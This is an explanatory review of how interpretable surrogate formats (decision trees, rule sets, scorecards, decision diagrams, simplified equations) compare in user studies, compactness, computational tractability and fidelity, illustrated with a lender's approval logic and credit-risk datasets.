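In an earlier study for the same paper, 24 students thought aloud as they did these tasks, which gives some idea of why weights are easier to remember. With the tree, students compared an attribute with a threshold, took the matching branch and repeated this until they reached an answer. From memory, they had to recall the attribute, threshold and next branch at every step. One student remembered a threshold of 0.72 as 0.56, and others forgot which attribute came next.

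With weights, some students did the multiplication and addition approximately, focusing on the attributes with the largest effects. Others skipped the arithmetic and formed an overall impression by remembering which way each attribute pushed the answer and checking whether its value was high or low. This doesn't require remembering the weights themselves.

Suppose a loan officer has forgotten the points on the lender's scorecard and remembers only that all four features count in an applicant's favour. If the officer approves anyone with at least three of them, the decisions still match the black box on 14 of the 16 combinations of features, only one fewer than with the actual scorecard.

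This shortcut works best when each attribute has a fairly constant effect. Bin Rawshan and colleagues describe the wine data as more linear than the mushroom data, and suggest this is one reason trees did better on mushrooms. The mushroom tree also had two fewer leaves than the wine tree. With only two datasets, the experiment can't separate the effect of linearity from that of tree size.

Explanation size had no significant effect. Some participants had either a depth-2 tree or three nonzero weights, and others had either a depth-3 tree or six nonzero weights. Zhang and colleagues also found that a tree's depth had very little effect on accuracy, though they too tested only small trees.

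### Reading the surrogate or predicting the network

Bin Rawshan and colleagues scored people only against the network. They considered it redundant to score them against the surrogate because its fidelity was fixed at 90%, but that doesn't determine how well people read the surrogate. If people match the network in 78.7% of cases, they could agree with the tree in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on which cases they get wrong.

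The earlier formula for *s* and *f* gives an estimate within that range. If people's errors are independent of the surrogate's, a score of 78.7% means people reproduced the tree's answers about 86% of the time, and the 65.6% score for weights means about 70%. But feedback makes independence doubtful, because participants could have learned to ignore the surrogate in cases where it was usually wrong.

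Selecting test cases where both the linear model and the tree reach 90% fidelity would also hide any disadvantage the linear model had if it agreed with the mushroom network less often than the tree did on ordinary cases. The experiment therefore shows how people use surrogates that are equally faithful on the cases shown, not which surrogate would help them most in practice.

The results are also limited to people who understood the basic instructions for reading a tree or a table of weights. About 300 others, nearly half of those who took a short comprehension test, failed it and were excluded.

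### Changing the network's answer

In the counterfactual trials, participants changed the value of one attribute and succeeded if this changed the network's output. They received no feedback. On the wine data, people with weights succeeded in 43.6% of trials and people with the tree in 26.8%. On the mushroom data, success rates did not differ significantly between formats.

People with the tree made smaller changes, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues think this is because those people remembered exact thresholds. A small change can cross the surrogate's boundary without crossing the network's. Suppose a surrogate tree rejects applicants whose debts are above 30% of their income, but the network's limit is 25%. If an applicant reduces their debts to 29%, the tree would accept them but the network would still reject them. Someone who knows only that less debt is better might reduce their debts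 further and be accepted.

So a surrogate's fidelity on existing cases can be a poor guide to how well it shows rejected applicants what to change. It can agree with the original model on 90% of applicants and still disagree about many of those just past its own threshold, which is where a minimal change puts people. Rejected applicants may then spend months making a change that turns out not to be enough.

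The low success rates don't show that participants misread the explanations, because a trial also counts as a failure when the participant's change alters the surrogate's output but not the network's. To separate the two kinds of failure, researchers would need to report how often participants' changes altered the surrogate's output as well as the network's.

### One rule set in four layouts

Yuan and colleagues changed only the layout of a set of 18 rules. The rules covered eight features, and each used at most three conditions to predict a high or low risk of disease. They came from diabetes data, but in a pilot study people could guess the answers from what they knew about the disease. The researchers therefore invented a disease and renamed the features after minerals, such as calcium and zinc.

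They recruited 338 people online, gave each person one of four layouts and analysed the results of 303. The baseline was ordinary text, with each rule's conditions written one after another. The other three layouts gave every feature its own column, so that conditions about calcium, for example, always appeared in the same place. In this aligned layout, the lender's rule set looks like this:

| Income | Debt | Guarantor | Savings | Decision |
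|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | | | approve |
| | | yes | yes | approve |

Of the three aligned layouts, one showed conditions in words, one used small graphics in which the position of a filled cell meant low, medium or high, and the third used both.

Participants answered two types of multiple-choice question. In the prediction task, they found the rules that matched a partial description, such as a high value of calcium, and said which prediction was most common among them. In the characterisation task, they worked in the other direction, for example by finding the most common value of magnesium among the rules that predicted high risk. With ordinary text, people took about 40 seconds per question in both tasks. The table shows how the other layouts compared:

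| Aligned layout | Prediction: time | Prediction: accuracy | Characterisation: time | Characterisation: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | −18.4 s | +3 points | −7.4 s | 0 points |
| Graphics | −19.4 s | +2 points | −11.5 s | −2 points |
| Both | −18.6 s | +2 points | −9.9 s | +1 point |

Alignment cut the time for the prediction task nearly in half. Replacing words with graphics saved only about one more second in that task and four in the other. Accuracy barely changed, but it was already close to 100% in the prediction task, so it had little room to improve. Confidence was about the same or slightly higher with most of the aligned layouts, although Yuan and colleagues had expected people to feel more confident with ordinary text because it was familiar.

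The main drawback of alignment is that it takes up more space. With at most three conditions per rule and eight columns, at least five of the eight cells in every row are empty. The gaps can also make it harder to read a single rule from start to finish. Alignment is therefore likely to help most when people need to compare rules, as both tasks required.

This may also help explain why the students in Huysmans and colleagues' study did so well with tables. A decision table lines up all the conditions that involve the same feature, while ordinary rules and trees scatter them. If this alignment accounts for much of the advantage, a designer could get that benefit by rearranging a rule set, without converting it into a full decision table.

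Yuan and colleagues asked about the rules as a collection, though, and did not ask anyone to work out the model's decision for a fully described patient. The most common prediction among the matching rules may differ from the model's prediction. They also note that they tested how well people read rules, not whether faster reading leads to better understanding of the model.

### Why the results conflict

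Earlier comparisons of rules with weights also disagree, as Bin Rawshan and colleagues describe. Ribeiro and colleagues found that rules from their method, Anchor, improved people's precision and reduced their effort in some forward-simulation tasks. Hase and Bansal found a clearer benefit from LIME's weights. One likely reason is that precision counts only the questions people chose to answer, whereas Hase and Bansal's participants had to answer every question.

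Prior training could also matter. The students in Huysmans and colleagues' study were new to all the formats, so the results may not apply to a loan officer who has used scorecards for years. Bibal and colleagues argue that students can be good participants because they have similar backgrounds and researchers know what they have been taught. That makes it easier to detect a difference between formats, but it doesn't show that experienced users would have the same difficulty.

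The biggest problem is that most of these experiments didn't hold the underlying function constant. Allahyari and Lavesson compared models from six algorithms, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared models from two, and the tree and list in Silva and colleagues' study behaved differently. Bin Rawshan and colleagues equalised fidelity, but two surrogates that each agree with a network on 90% of cases can disagree with each other on up to 20%. The results of these experiments therefore combine the effects of format and of what each model had learned.

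Yuan and colleagues held the function constant, since all their participants worked with the same 18 rules. Their experiment isolates the effect of layout within a rule set, but it doesn't compare rules with trees or weights. Huysmans and colleagues' result isolates the effect of format only to the extent that their tables, trees and rules encoded the same decisions.

Researchers can always arrange this for trees, tables, rule sets and rule lists. Weights are harder because they can't reproduce some policies, including the lender's. A fair test would need a simpler policy, such as approving everyone with high income and low debt. That policy can be written as one rule with two conditions, or as a scorecard with one point for each condition and a threshold of two. But a test restricted to such policies would leave out the interactions that weights can't express, which are where rules are most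 useful.

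## Why is the same decision logic short in one format and long in another?

The branches of a tree never rejoin, so a test that matters in two branches has to appear in both. The lender's second rule matters for applicants with high income and high debt, and also for applicants without high income. The tree therefore contains the tests for a guarantor and savings twice, and takes six tests to express the rule set's four conditions.

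Learning algorithms run into the same problem. *Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) tested two of them on the same logic, with letters in place of the lender's features and the correct answers for all 16 combinations. The paper's own rule-learning algorithm found the two rules. CART, a standard algorithm for learning trees, needed a tree of depth 4 to fit the data.

### How quickly the copies multiply

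Suppose the lender keeps adding ways to qualify, each requiring an applicant to meet two new conditions. With *k* ways to qualify, the rule set has *k* rules and 2*k* conditions.

The tree can start with the first pair and approve anyone who meets both conditions. But applicants can fail the pair in two ways, with a "no" to the first question or with a "yes" and then a "no". These two groups end up in different branches, and each branch needs a complete tree for the remaining *k* − 1 pairs. If T(*k*) is the number of tests, then

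T(*k*) = 2 + 2T(*k* − 1), with T(0) = 0

and so T(*k*) = 2^(*k*+1) − 2.

| Pairs, *k* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in the rule set | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Tests in the tree | 2 | 6 | 14 | 30 | 62 | 2,046 |

A cleverer order of questions wouldn't avoid this growth, because any tree for this logic needs at least 2^*k* leaves that reject:

1. Consider the applicants who meet exactly one condition in every pair. There are 2^*k* of them, and the lender rejects them all.
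2. Suppose two of them reach the same leaf. They must differ in some pair, where one meets only the first condition and the other only the second.
3. The path to that leaf can't include a test of either condition, because the two applicants would have given different answers and gone separate ways.
4. Now take one of the two and let them meet both conditions in that pair. The new applicant follows the same path to the same leaf, which rejects them, although the lender would approve them.
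5. The tree is therefore wrong. In a correct tree, all 2^*k* applicants reach different leaves.

With five pairs, that is at least 32 rejecting leaves, and the smallest possible tree has 62 tests. Let T(*k*) be the minimum number of tests for *k* pairs. Whichever condition a tree tests first, a "no" rules out that pair and leaves a full tree to build for the other *k* − 1 pairs. After a "yes", the pair's other condition is enough for approval, so the tree must test that condition somewhere and also handle the other *k* − 1 pairs. T(*k*) is therefore at least 2 + 2T(*k* − 1).

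### What a size limit does to fidelity

Researchers usually limit a surrogate's size before they fit it. The limit then costs a tree fidelity that it wouldn't cost a rule set. For the lender, with all 16 combinations counted equally, the best possible results are as follows:

| Conditions or tests allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule set: combinations matched | 9 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
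| Tree: combinations matched | 9 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 15 | 15 | 16 |

The best tree with four tests checks income first, then debt if income is high, or the guarantor and savings if it isn't. It gets 15 of the 16 combinations right, but wrongly rejects applicants who have high income, high debt, a guarantor and savings. The scorecard also gets 15 right, but its error is on a different combination.

The gap widens with more pairs. With three pairs, a rule set with six conditions can match all 64 combinations. The best tree with six tests matches 55, or 86%, and a tree can reach that figure while ignoring the third pair. A researcher who gave both formats the same limit might conclude that rules suit this black box better, even though a larger tree would have been just as faithful.

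### Logic that suits a tree or a scorecard

Some logic is shorter as a tree. The standard example is parity, where the decision depends on whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. If a lender asks three yes-or-no questions and approves anyone with an odd number of yes answers, a tree needs seven tests: one for the first question, two for the second and four for the third.

Written as rules, this logic takes twelve conditions. Changing any one answer reverses the decision, so a rule that left out a question would cover two applicants who should get opposite decisions. Each rule therefore has to state all three answers and covers only one combination. Four combinations lead to approval, so there are four rules with three conditions each. The tree is shorter because the first question appears once at the top, while the rules repeat it four times.

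With *n* questions, the rules need *n* × 2^(*n*−1) conditions and the tree needs 2^*n* − 1 tests, so the rules are about *n*/2 times as long. This difference is much smaller than the one for separate pairs, where the tree is longer. You can turn a tree into rules by writing one rule for each approving leaf. Each rule has no more conditions than the tree's depth, which limits the total length of the rules, but there is no similar limit on the size of a tree made from rules.

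The comparison also depends on the unit. The parity tree has eight leaves and the rule set has four rules, so the rule set is shorter by that count.

Trees and if-then rules both need many conditions to express counting. *Explainable AI using expressive Boolean formulas* (Rosenberg, Brubaker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rule that holds if at least three of five features are present, like a checklist of symptoms. A tree trained on this rule had 19 tests. If-then rules need one rule for each possible trio, for a total of ten rules and 30 conditions. A scorecard needs only one point per feature and a threshold of three.

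| Logic | Rule set | Tree | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of five separate pairs | 10 conditions | 62 tests | impossible |
| Odd number of three answers | 12 conditions | 7 tests | impossible |
| At least three of five answers | 30 conditions | 19 tests | 5 weights |

None of the three formats is always the most compact. The choice between them depends on the black box's logic, which nobody knows beforehand, so it makes sense to fit surrogates in several formats.

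### The half that a rule set leaves out

A rule set is also short because a single default covers everyone it rejects. Writing out the lender's rejections takes four rules, one for each way of failing both pairs:

- If income is not high and there is no guarantor, reject.
- If income is not high and there are no savings, reject.
- If debt is high and there is no guarantor, reject.
- If debt is high and there are no savings, reject.

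The rejection rules contain eight conditions in total, compared with four for the approval rules. With five pairs, approval would take ten conditions, while rejection would take 32 rules with five conditions each. Longer rules increase the contrast. Cooper and colleagues note that if one decision takes *k* separate rules with *k* conditions each, the opposite decision takes *k*^*k* rules, or 27 when *k* is 3.

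Rejected applicants are often the ones who want an explanation, so Cooper and colleagues call a model interpretable only if a small number of features is enough to explain every decision, whether approval or rejection. They prove that if *k* features are always enough, a rule set can express the approvals with at most *k*^*k* rules of at most *k* conditions each, however many features the data contain.

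By this standard, the lender's logic is very simple, since two features are enough to explain any decision. This can be hard to see in the tree. An applicant with high income, high debt, a guarantor and no savings goes through four tests before being rejected, although high debt and no savings are enough to explain the rejection. Parity is at the other extreme, because an explanation of any decision has to mention every feature. It is still easy to say what would reverse the decision, since changing any one answer will do.

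Cooper and colleagues also compared their rules with CART's trees on 11 datasets, and usually found fewer than half as many rules as leaves. Part of that gap arises because the leaves cover both decisions and the rules cover only one. The rule sets were also sometimes less accurate. In the study's largest setting, the trees for data on criminal reoffending had about 51 leaves and the rule sets about 6 rules, with nearly equal accuracy. But on data about noughts and crosses, the rule sets had 15 rules against the trees' 34 leaves and were right 78% of the time, compared with 92% for the trees.

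### Why a longer model needn't take longer to use

For a loan officer deciding on one applicant, the relevant measure of a tree is its question depth, which averaged 2.625 tests in the earlier calculation.

The average number of checks is the same for the rules if the officer reads them in order and stops as soon as possible. The first rule takes one check if income isn't high and two if it is, or 1.5 on average. It approves a quarter of applicants. The other three quarters go on to the second rule, which also takes 1.5 checks on average, so the total is 1.5 + 0.75 × 1.5 = 2.625.

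This is no coincidence, because the officer asks the same questions in the same order either way. The tree simply writes out every route that a reader of the rules might take. With *k* pairs, both formats take an average of

6 × (1 − (3/4)^*k*)

checks. For five pairs, that is about 4.6, whether the officer has ten conditions on the page or 62 tests. However many pairs the lender adds, the average stays below six.

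Total length still matters for questions about the whole policy, such as whether the lender ever approves anyone with high debt. A tree with 62 tests also takes up more space, and the reader has to find the right branch. But if people make the same checks in two formats, a difference in total length is weak evidence that one will be slower to use for individual cases.

The formats differ when rules share features. In the parity example, the tree always takes three checks. Someone who works through the four rules one by one and checks each condition afresh makes six checks on average, because the rules test the same features repeatedly. A reader who remembers earlier answers needs only three checks, but has to keep those answers in mind.

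### A count for comparing trees, rule sets and rule lists

Researchers have tried to put this kind of effort into a score. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) proposes CREP, short for Complexity of Rules with Empirical Probability:

CREP = Σ_r (number of conditions for rule *r*) × (share of training cases that rule *r* covers)

In a tree, each path counts as a rule. In a rule list, each rule also depends on the conditions of all the rules above it. In a rule set, only the default depends on the other rules' conditions, since it applies when all of them fail.

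For the lender, with all combinations equally common, the tree has a CREP of 2.625, the same as its average number of tests. The other two formats score higher:

- As a rule set, each rule has two conditions and covers a quarter of applicants. The default has four and covers 9/16. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 + 2.25 = 3.25, if an applicant who meets both rules counts under each.
- As a rule list, the second rule has four conditions and covers the 3/16 of applicants who reach it and meet it. The total is 0.5 + 0.75 + 2.25 = 3.5.

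CREP gives more weight to rules that people use often, unlike a count of rules. In tests on ten datasets, a method that produced rule lists tended to have the fewest rules but a high CREP. The paper concludes that trees are the better choice when interpretability matters, because a short list can still take a lot of work to apply to each case.

CREP leads to that conclusion partly because it counts every condition of every earlier rule, even though a reader can drop a rule at the first condition that fails. In the lender example, a reader who does this makes 2.625 checks in all three formats, so the differences in CREP come from unnecessary checks. CREP may be more useful as a measure of how much a reader has to take into account to understand a later rule correctly.

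### Fewer parts that are harder to read

Combining several conditions in each test can also shorten a tree. Craven and Shavlik did this in TREPAN with *m*-of-*n* tests, which hold if at least *m* of *n* listed conditions are true. In their example, "at least 2 of *a*, not *b*, and *c*" replaces three rules that each have two conditions.

These tests remove the copying from the lender's tree. The first test checks whether the applicant has both high income and low debt, and the second checks whether they have both a guarantor and savings. Everyone who fails a pair now follows the same branch, so two tests are enough for two pairs, and five for five pairs. But the two tests still contain four conditions, the same number as the rule set.

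Craven and Shavlik reported both counts when they compared TREPAN's trees with those that C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned from the original data. They counted an ordinary test as one symbol and an *m*-of-*n* test as *n* symbols.

| Data | C4.5: tests | TREPAN: tests | C4.5: symbols | TREPAN: symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 17.5 | 11.8 | 17.5 | 20.8 |
| DNA promoters | 11.2 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 23.8 |
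| Protein coding | 155.0 | 10.0 | 155.0 | 36.0 |
| Congressional votes | 20.1 | 11.2 | 20.1 | 20.8 |

TREPAN's trees had fewer tests on all four datasets but more symbols on three. Only the protein-coding tree was clearly smaller by both counts. Symbol counts may also understate the work of reading a tree, because the reader of an *m*-of-*n* test has to tally how many conditions are met. The two algorithms also learned different functions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the tests.

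Decision diagrams avoid the copying in another way. They work like trees, except that branches can rejoin. As a diagram, the lender's logic takes four tests:

1. Is income high? If yes, go to 2. If no, go to 3.
2. Is debt low? If yes, approve. If no, go to 3.
3. Is there a guarantor? If yes, go to 4. If no, reject.
4. Are there savings? If yes, approve. If no, reject.

Two routes lead to the third question, so the diagram contains it only once. Each applicant still answers the same questions as in the tree. For five pairs, the diagram contains 10 tests and the tree contains 62. Diagrams also shorten the other two examples, from 7 tests to 5 for parity and from 19 to 9 for "at least three of five".

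The drawback is that a reader's position in the diagram no longer shows how they got there. In the tree, someone looking at a guarantor test can follow the branch back to the top and see what the applicant has already answered. At the same test in the diagram, the applicant may have low income or high debt, and the reader has to remember which. The reader can reach a decision without this information but needs it to explain the decision.

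Mues and colleagues compared decision trees and decision diagrams on their credit-scoring rules. For data from a Benelux bank, the tree had 12 tests, and sharing a repeated part in the diagram reduced them to 9. For German credit data, the tree had 8 tests and sharing saved none. Two datasets are too few to show how common repeated parts are, but the saving is easy to check for any surrogate.

Reordering the conditions can also make a table smaller. In a small example with three conditions, changing the order reduced the table from five columns to four. For the German data, combining columns and choosing the best order reduced 6,600 columns to 11. So the size of a tree or table can depend as much on how carefully someone arranged it as on the logic it contains.

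### Which questions can a computer answer quickly?

A format can be short and still make some questions hard to answer. For example, an auditor may want to know how many kinds of applicant the lender approves. In the tree, the three approving leaves cover 4, 1 and 2 combinations, and since no combination reaches two leaves, the answer is 7. The two rules cover 4 combinations each, but adding them gives 8, because one combination meets both rules and is counted twice. Correcting for double counting takes a lot of work when many rules overlap.

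Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, studied nine such tasks, including counting the approved cases, finding the smallest change that reverses a decision, and checking whether a higher income could ever turn an approval into a rejection. Fast algorithms exist for all nine on decision trees. On rule sets, rule lists, random forests and neural networks, all nine are NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can be fast for every model of these types unless P = NP, an open question.

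"Fast" here means that the time grows moderately with the length of the written model, and a tree may be far longer than the equivalent rule set. With 20 pairs, the rule set has 40 conditions and the tree has more than two million tests, all of which even a fast algorithm has to process. A tree is therefore easier to work with partly because everything has already been written out.

The ranking of model classes in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, mentioned earlier, rests on results like these, and it depends on the question:

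| Question | Trees and decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* answers reverse the decision? | fast | fast | hard |
| Do these particular answers settle the decision? | fast | fast | hard |
| Do any *k* of the answers settle the decision? | hard | fast | harder still |
| How many inputs that share these answers get approved? | fast | hard | hard |

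(The diagrams in this comparison never test the same feature twice on one path.)

Trees and linear models each make one task easier. With a linear model, it is easier to find the shortest reason for a decision. A computer can start with the answers that contribute most and add others until the remaining answers could not reverse the decision. On the lender's scorecard, a guarantor and savings give four points, which is enough for approval. In a tree, the path may include tests that do not affect the decision, as in the rejection above, and finding the smallest set of answers that guarantees the decision can require a long search.

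Counting is hard for linear models in general because many combinations of weights can reach the threshold. But the paper also shows that counting becomes manageable when the weights are small whole numbers, as on a scorecard.

### What worst-case results mean for a reader

All these results describe how the work grows for the hardest models in a class. A surrogate that people can read is small, and it may also take much less work than the hardest models in its class. A computer can check all 16 of the lender's combinations almost instantly. When the pairs are separate, anyone can count the rejections directly from the rules. Each pair can fail in three ways, so *k* pairs give 3^*k* rejected combinations.

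A hard problem may be solvable in practice even for larger models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports that leading solvers for one common type of optimisation problem have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware. A lender could use such a solver to find the smallest change that would get an applicant approved, and tell the applicant what it is.

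The results don't measure how long people take either. A person can't run an algorithm on a tree with thousands of tests, even if a computer could do it in a moment. But the results can suggest where people might struggle. For example, if counting the cases a rule set approves requires a correction for overlapping rules, people estimating how often it approves may well forget the correction. Testing that prediction would require an experiment.

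The lower bound for separate pairs applies to every tree for that logic, rather than describing the worst tree in a class. No tree can express five separate pairs with fewer than 62 ordinary tests, so a designer who wants something shorter has to change the format, allow more complicated tests or give up some fidelity.

### When a small surrogate exists at all

These examples concern particular functions. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask more generally whether a tree built from a given collection of simple tests can approximate a black box. They prove that exactly one of three things is true, provided the tests are not too flexible in how they can divide up data:

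1. On some distributions of the data, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the black box.
2. A tree can always get as close as one likes, but no formula based only on the permitted error limits how deep it has to be.
3. A single depth is enough for every distribution of the data and every level of accuracy.

Suppose a black box approves all points inside a circle. In the first case, a tree can make only vertical cuts, so it can't separate points that lie directly above one another. In the second, it can make straight cuts in any direction and get as close to the circle as one likes, but it needs more and more cuts if the data crowd around the edge. In the third, there is an empty gap around the circle, so a polygon with a fixed number of sides can be drawn within the gap and separate the points perfectly.

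Surprisingly, there are no cases in between, such as a black box whose required depth grows slowly but without limit as the permitted error shrinks.

Bressan and colleagues then show that the same three cases exist for many other measures of complexity. The measure must give a single test a score of 0. Joining two models with "and" or "or" may add at most 1 to the sum of their scores, and reversing a model's decisions may add at most 1 to its score. Depth satisfies these conditions after a small adjustment, and so does the size of a logical circuit.

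The number of tests in a tree doesn't satisfy them. In the lender example, each rule alone takes two tests as a tree, but the two together take six. Even so, a tree of depth *d* has at most 2^*d* − 1 tests and can be rewritten as at most 2^*d* rules with up to *d* conditions each. So if some fixed depth is always enough, some fixed number of tests or rules is too.

Changing the format can't turn a surrogate of limited size into one that has to grow forever, but it can make the limit much larger. The theorem applies equally to 10 conditions and 62 tests, since both are fixed numbers. Any black box with a fixed set of yes-or-no features belongs to the third case if the tree can test every feature, because a tree that tests all of them reproduces the black box exactly. The theorem is therefore little help in choosing between a tree and a rule set for a lender.

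### What perfect fidelity costs

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, measured how large a tree has to be to reproduce a random forest exactly. They call the result a born-again tree. Their algorithm starts from the fact that all the thresholds in the forest together divide the input space into boxes, and that the forest gives a single answer within each box. It then finds the best tree for a region in three steps:

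1. If every box in the region has the same answer, a single leaf is enough.
2. Otherwise, try the possible cuts and find the best tree for each of the two parts.
3. Keep the cut that gives the smallest result, and store it in case the same region comes up again.

The number of regions can grow enormously with the number of features, and Vidal and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard. They still solved it exactly for six datasets, using forests of ten trees, each with a depth of at most 3. They also proved that the exact tree never has to be deeper than the sum of the depths of the forest's trees. That limit was 30 for these forests, but the shallowest exact trees averaged a depth of 9.3.

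The number of leaves was a bigger problem:

| Data | Whole forest | Exact tree, smallest depth | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Smallest-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
| FICO credit data | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
| Average of six datasets | 51 | 567 | 227 | 33 |

On average, even the exact tree with the fewest leaves had more than four times as many leaves as the whole forest. A forest can be compact because it combines the votes of several small trees, whereas a single tree has to include the result for every combination of votes that matters. This is the lender's copying problem on a larger scale. It doesn't always occur, since in the FICO result the smallest exact tree had fewer leaves than the forest.

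Vidal and colleagues pruned the smallest-depth trees by deleting every test that sent all the training cases the same way, which removed about 94% of the leaves. Many of the deleted branches dealt with inputs that may never occur, such as a patient who is both male and pregnant. The forest still makes a prediction for such a patient, so an exact tree must reproduce it.

The pruned trees still give the same answer as the forest for every training case, and their average accuracy on new cases was 0.803, compared with 0.804 for the forest. Most of the exact trees' size therefore came from matching the forest on every possible input, including where there were no data. A lender might accept the smaller tree, but an applicant with an unusual combination of answers could get a different decision from the forest's if the branch covering that combination had been deleted.

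## How much fidelity is lost when the format changes?

On real data, the loss depends mostly on what information the new format discards. Lumadjeng and colleagues measured this by rewriting one fitted model in four simpler forms and comparing each with the original. The original is an equation that anyone can inspect, but for one loan dataset it has 42 features, so few people would understand much of it.

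### What each form leaves out

The equation raises each feature to a power and multiplies the results together:

z(x) = α × x₁^β₁ × x₂^β₂ × … × x_m^β_m

Another formula turns z into a probability of default or fraud. If α is positive, the risk rises with features that have positive powers and falls with features that have negative ones. The further a power is from zero, the stronger the effect.

The pruned equation keeps only the features with the strongest effects. The directional rule also replaces every remaining power with +1 or −1. The scorecard and the tally turn each remaining feature into a yes-or-no condition, usually whether it is above or below its median.

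| Form | Features | Values | Direction of effect | Strength of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equation | all | exact | kept | exact |
| Pruned equation | some | exact | kept | exact |
| Directional rule | some | exact | kept | dropped |
| Scorecard | some | yes or no | kept | rounded to 1–5 points |
| Tally | some | yes or no | kept | dropped |

Lumadjeng and colleagues drop the weakest features first because this limits the worst-case change in the score. They scale every feature to between 0.01 and 10.01, which keeps its logarithm within about 4.6 of zero. Dropping a feature with power β therefore changes the logarithm of the score by at most about 4.6 × |β|. This limit identifies the safest features to drop, but it doesn't guarantee that dropping them is harmless, since a feature with a power of 0.4 could still change the score by a factor of about six.

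### One applicant in each form

The credit-card scorecard mentioned earlier comes from an equation with three features left after pruning:

z = *c* × utilisation^1.4 × months employed^−0.9 × age^−0.4

Here *c* is positive, and utilisation is how much of the credit limit the customer uses. Lumadjeng and colleagues give the strongest feature five points and each other feature a proportional number, rounded, with a minimum of one. Employment gets 5 × 0.9/1.4 ≈ 3.2, which rounds to 3, and age gets 5 × 0.4/1.4 ≈ 1.4, which rounds to 1.

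The tally flags an applicant as risky at 2 points or more, and the scorecard does so at 6 or more. An applicant with high utilisation and a short time in employment, but not a low age, gets 2 on the tally and 8 on the scorecard, so both flag the applicant. The two disagree on only one of the eight possible combinations. An applicant with a short time in employment and a low age, but without high utilisation, gets 2 on the tally and 4 on the scorecard, so only the tally flags the applicant.

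Both forms ignore how far a value is from the median. Someone just above the median for utilisation gets the same five points as someone who has used their entire limit, while someone just below the median gets none.

The directional rule keeps the exact values but treats all three features as equally strong. Suppose two applicants have the same time in employment, but the first has twice the scaled utilisation and twice the scaled age of the second. The equation gives the first applicant twice the score, because 2^1.4 × 2^−0.4 = 2. The directional rule gives both applicants the same score, because the two differences cancel.

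### Results on four datasets

All these forms produce scores, so Lumadjeng and colleagues measured fidelity by comparing how each form ranks customers. Their measure, Kendall's τ_b, is 1 if two forms rank customers in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. If there are no ties, a value of 0.846 means two forms order about 92% of customer pairs the same way.

They also measured how well each form finds actual defaults or frauds, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that are flagged. A score that ranks cases at random has an area roughly equal to the share of real cases in the data, which the table gives in brackets. The results are averages over five random splits of the data.

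| Data | Measure | Full | Pruned | Directional | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan (10.1%) | Rank agreement | 1 | 0.846 | 0.568 | 0.206 | 0.196 |
| | Predictive performance | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 | 0.300 |
| Fraudecom (9.4%) | Rank agreement | 1 | 0.845 | 0.831 | 0.670 | 0.656 |
| | Predictive performance | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 | 0.291 |
| Default (22.1%) | Rank agreement | 1 | 0.820 | 0.744 | 0.375 | 0.530 |
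| | Predictive performance | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.303 | 0.334 |
| Creditcard (0.2%) | Rank agreement | 1 | 0.698 | 0.614 | 0.259 | 0.406 |
| | Predictive performance | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

Pruning hardly affected predictive performance, even on the Loan data, where it cut 42 features to six or seven. It did change the ranking, especially on the Creditcard data. But more than 99% of the pairs in that dataset are two legitimate payments, and swapping their order doesn't affect fraud detection. Rank agreement can therefore fall substantially without practical harm when the cases that matter are rare.

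The scorecard and tally lost much more. Ties explain only a little of this loss on the Loan data. A tally that never put two customers in the wrong order would still score about 0.89 if each of seven conditions held for half the customers, independently of the others.

A more likely explanation is that the Loan equation depends on a ratio. In one of the five fits, the two largest powers were +1.92 for total interest received and −1.77 for total payments, so the score depends largely on interest as a share of payments. The scorecard gives five points for high interest and five for low payments. But customers who have paid a lot of interest have usually paid a lot in total, so many of them meet only one condition, whatever their ratio. The directional rule keeps the ratio, which may be why it did better.

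On the Creditcard data, the point-based forms were nearly useless. Lumadjeng and colleagues attribute this to the features, which are anonymised combinations of the original variables, but the median cut-offs alone could cause it. If three independent conditions each hold for half of all payments, one payment in eight meets all three. Even if every fraud were among them, only about 1.4% of the flagged payments would be fraudulent.

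These results fairly measure the loss from converting this equation mechanically, but not how well scorecards can perform. Lumadjeng and colleagues fixed the cut-offs at the median to isolate the effect of using yes-or-no conditions. Their points also come from powers fitted to exact values, which may not suit those conditions. On the Default data, the tally beat the scorecard on both measures, although it contains less information. A scorecard with cut-offs and points chosen from the data would probably do better.

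### Predicting the loss beforehand

For the directional rule, Lumadjeng and colleagues can estimate the loss of fidelity without testing the rule. Taking logarithms turns both the equation and the rule into weighted sums, whose correlation is

ρ = βᵀΣd / (√(βᵀΣβ) × √(dᵀΣd))

Here β is the list of fitted powers, and d is the list of their signs, with a zero for each dropped feature. Σ is the covariance matrix of the features' logarithms, which records how much each one varies and how they vary together. If the logarithms follow a bell-shaped distribution or a similar one, the predicted rank agreement is

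τ = (2/π) × arcsin(ρ)

Suppose the three logarithms in the credit-card example are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Then ρ = 2.7/(1.71 × 1.73) ≈ 0.91 and τ ≈ 0.73. If the powers were 1.4, −0.1 and −0.1 instead, τ would be only about 0.46, because the rule would give two almost irrelevant features the same influence as the important one.

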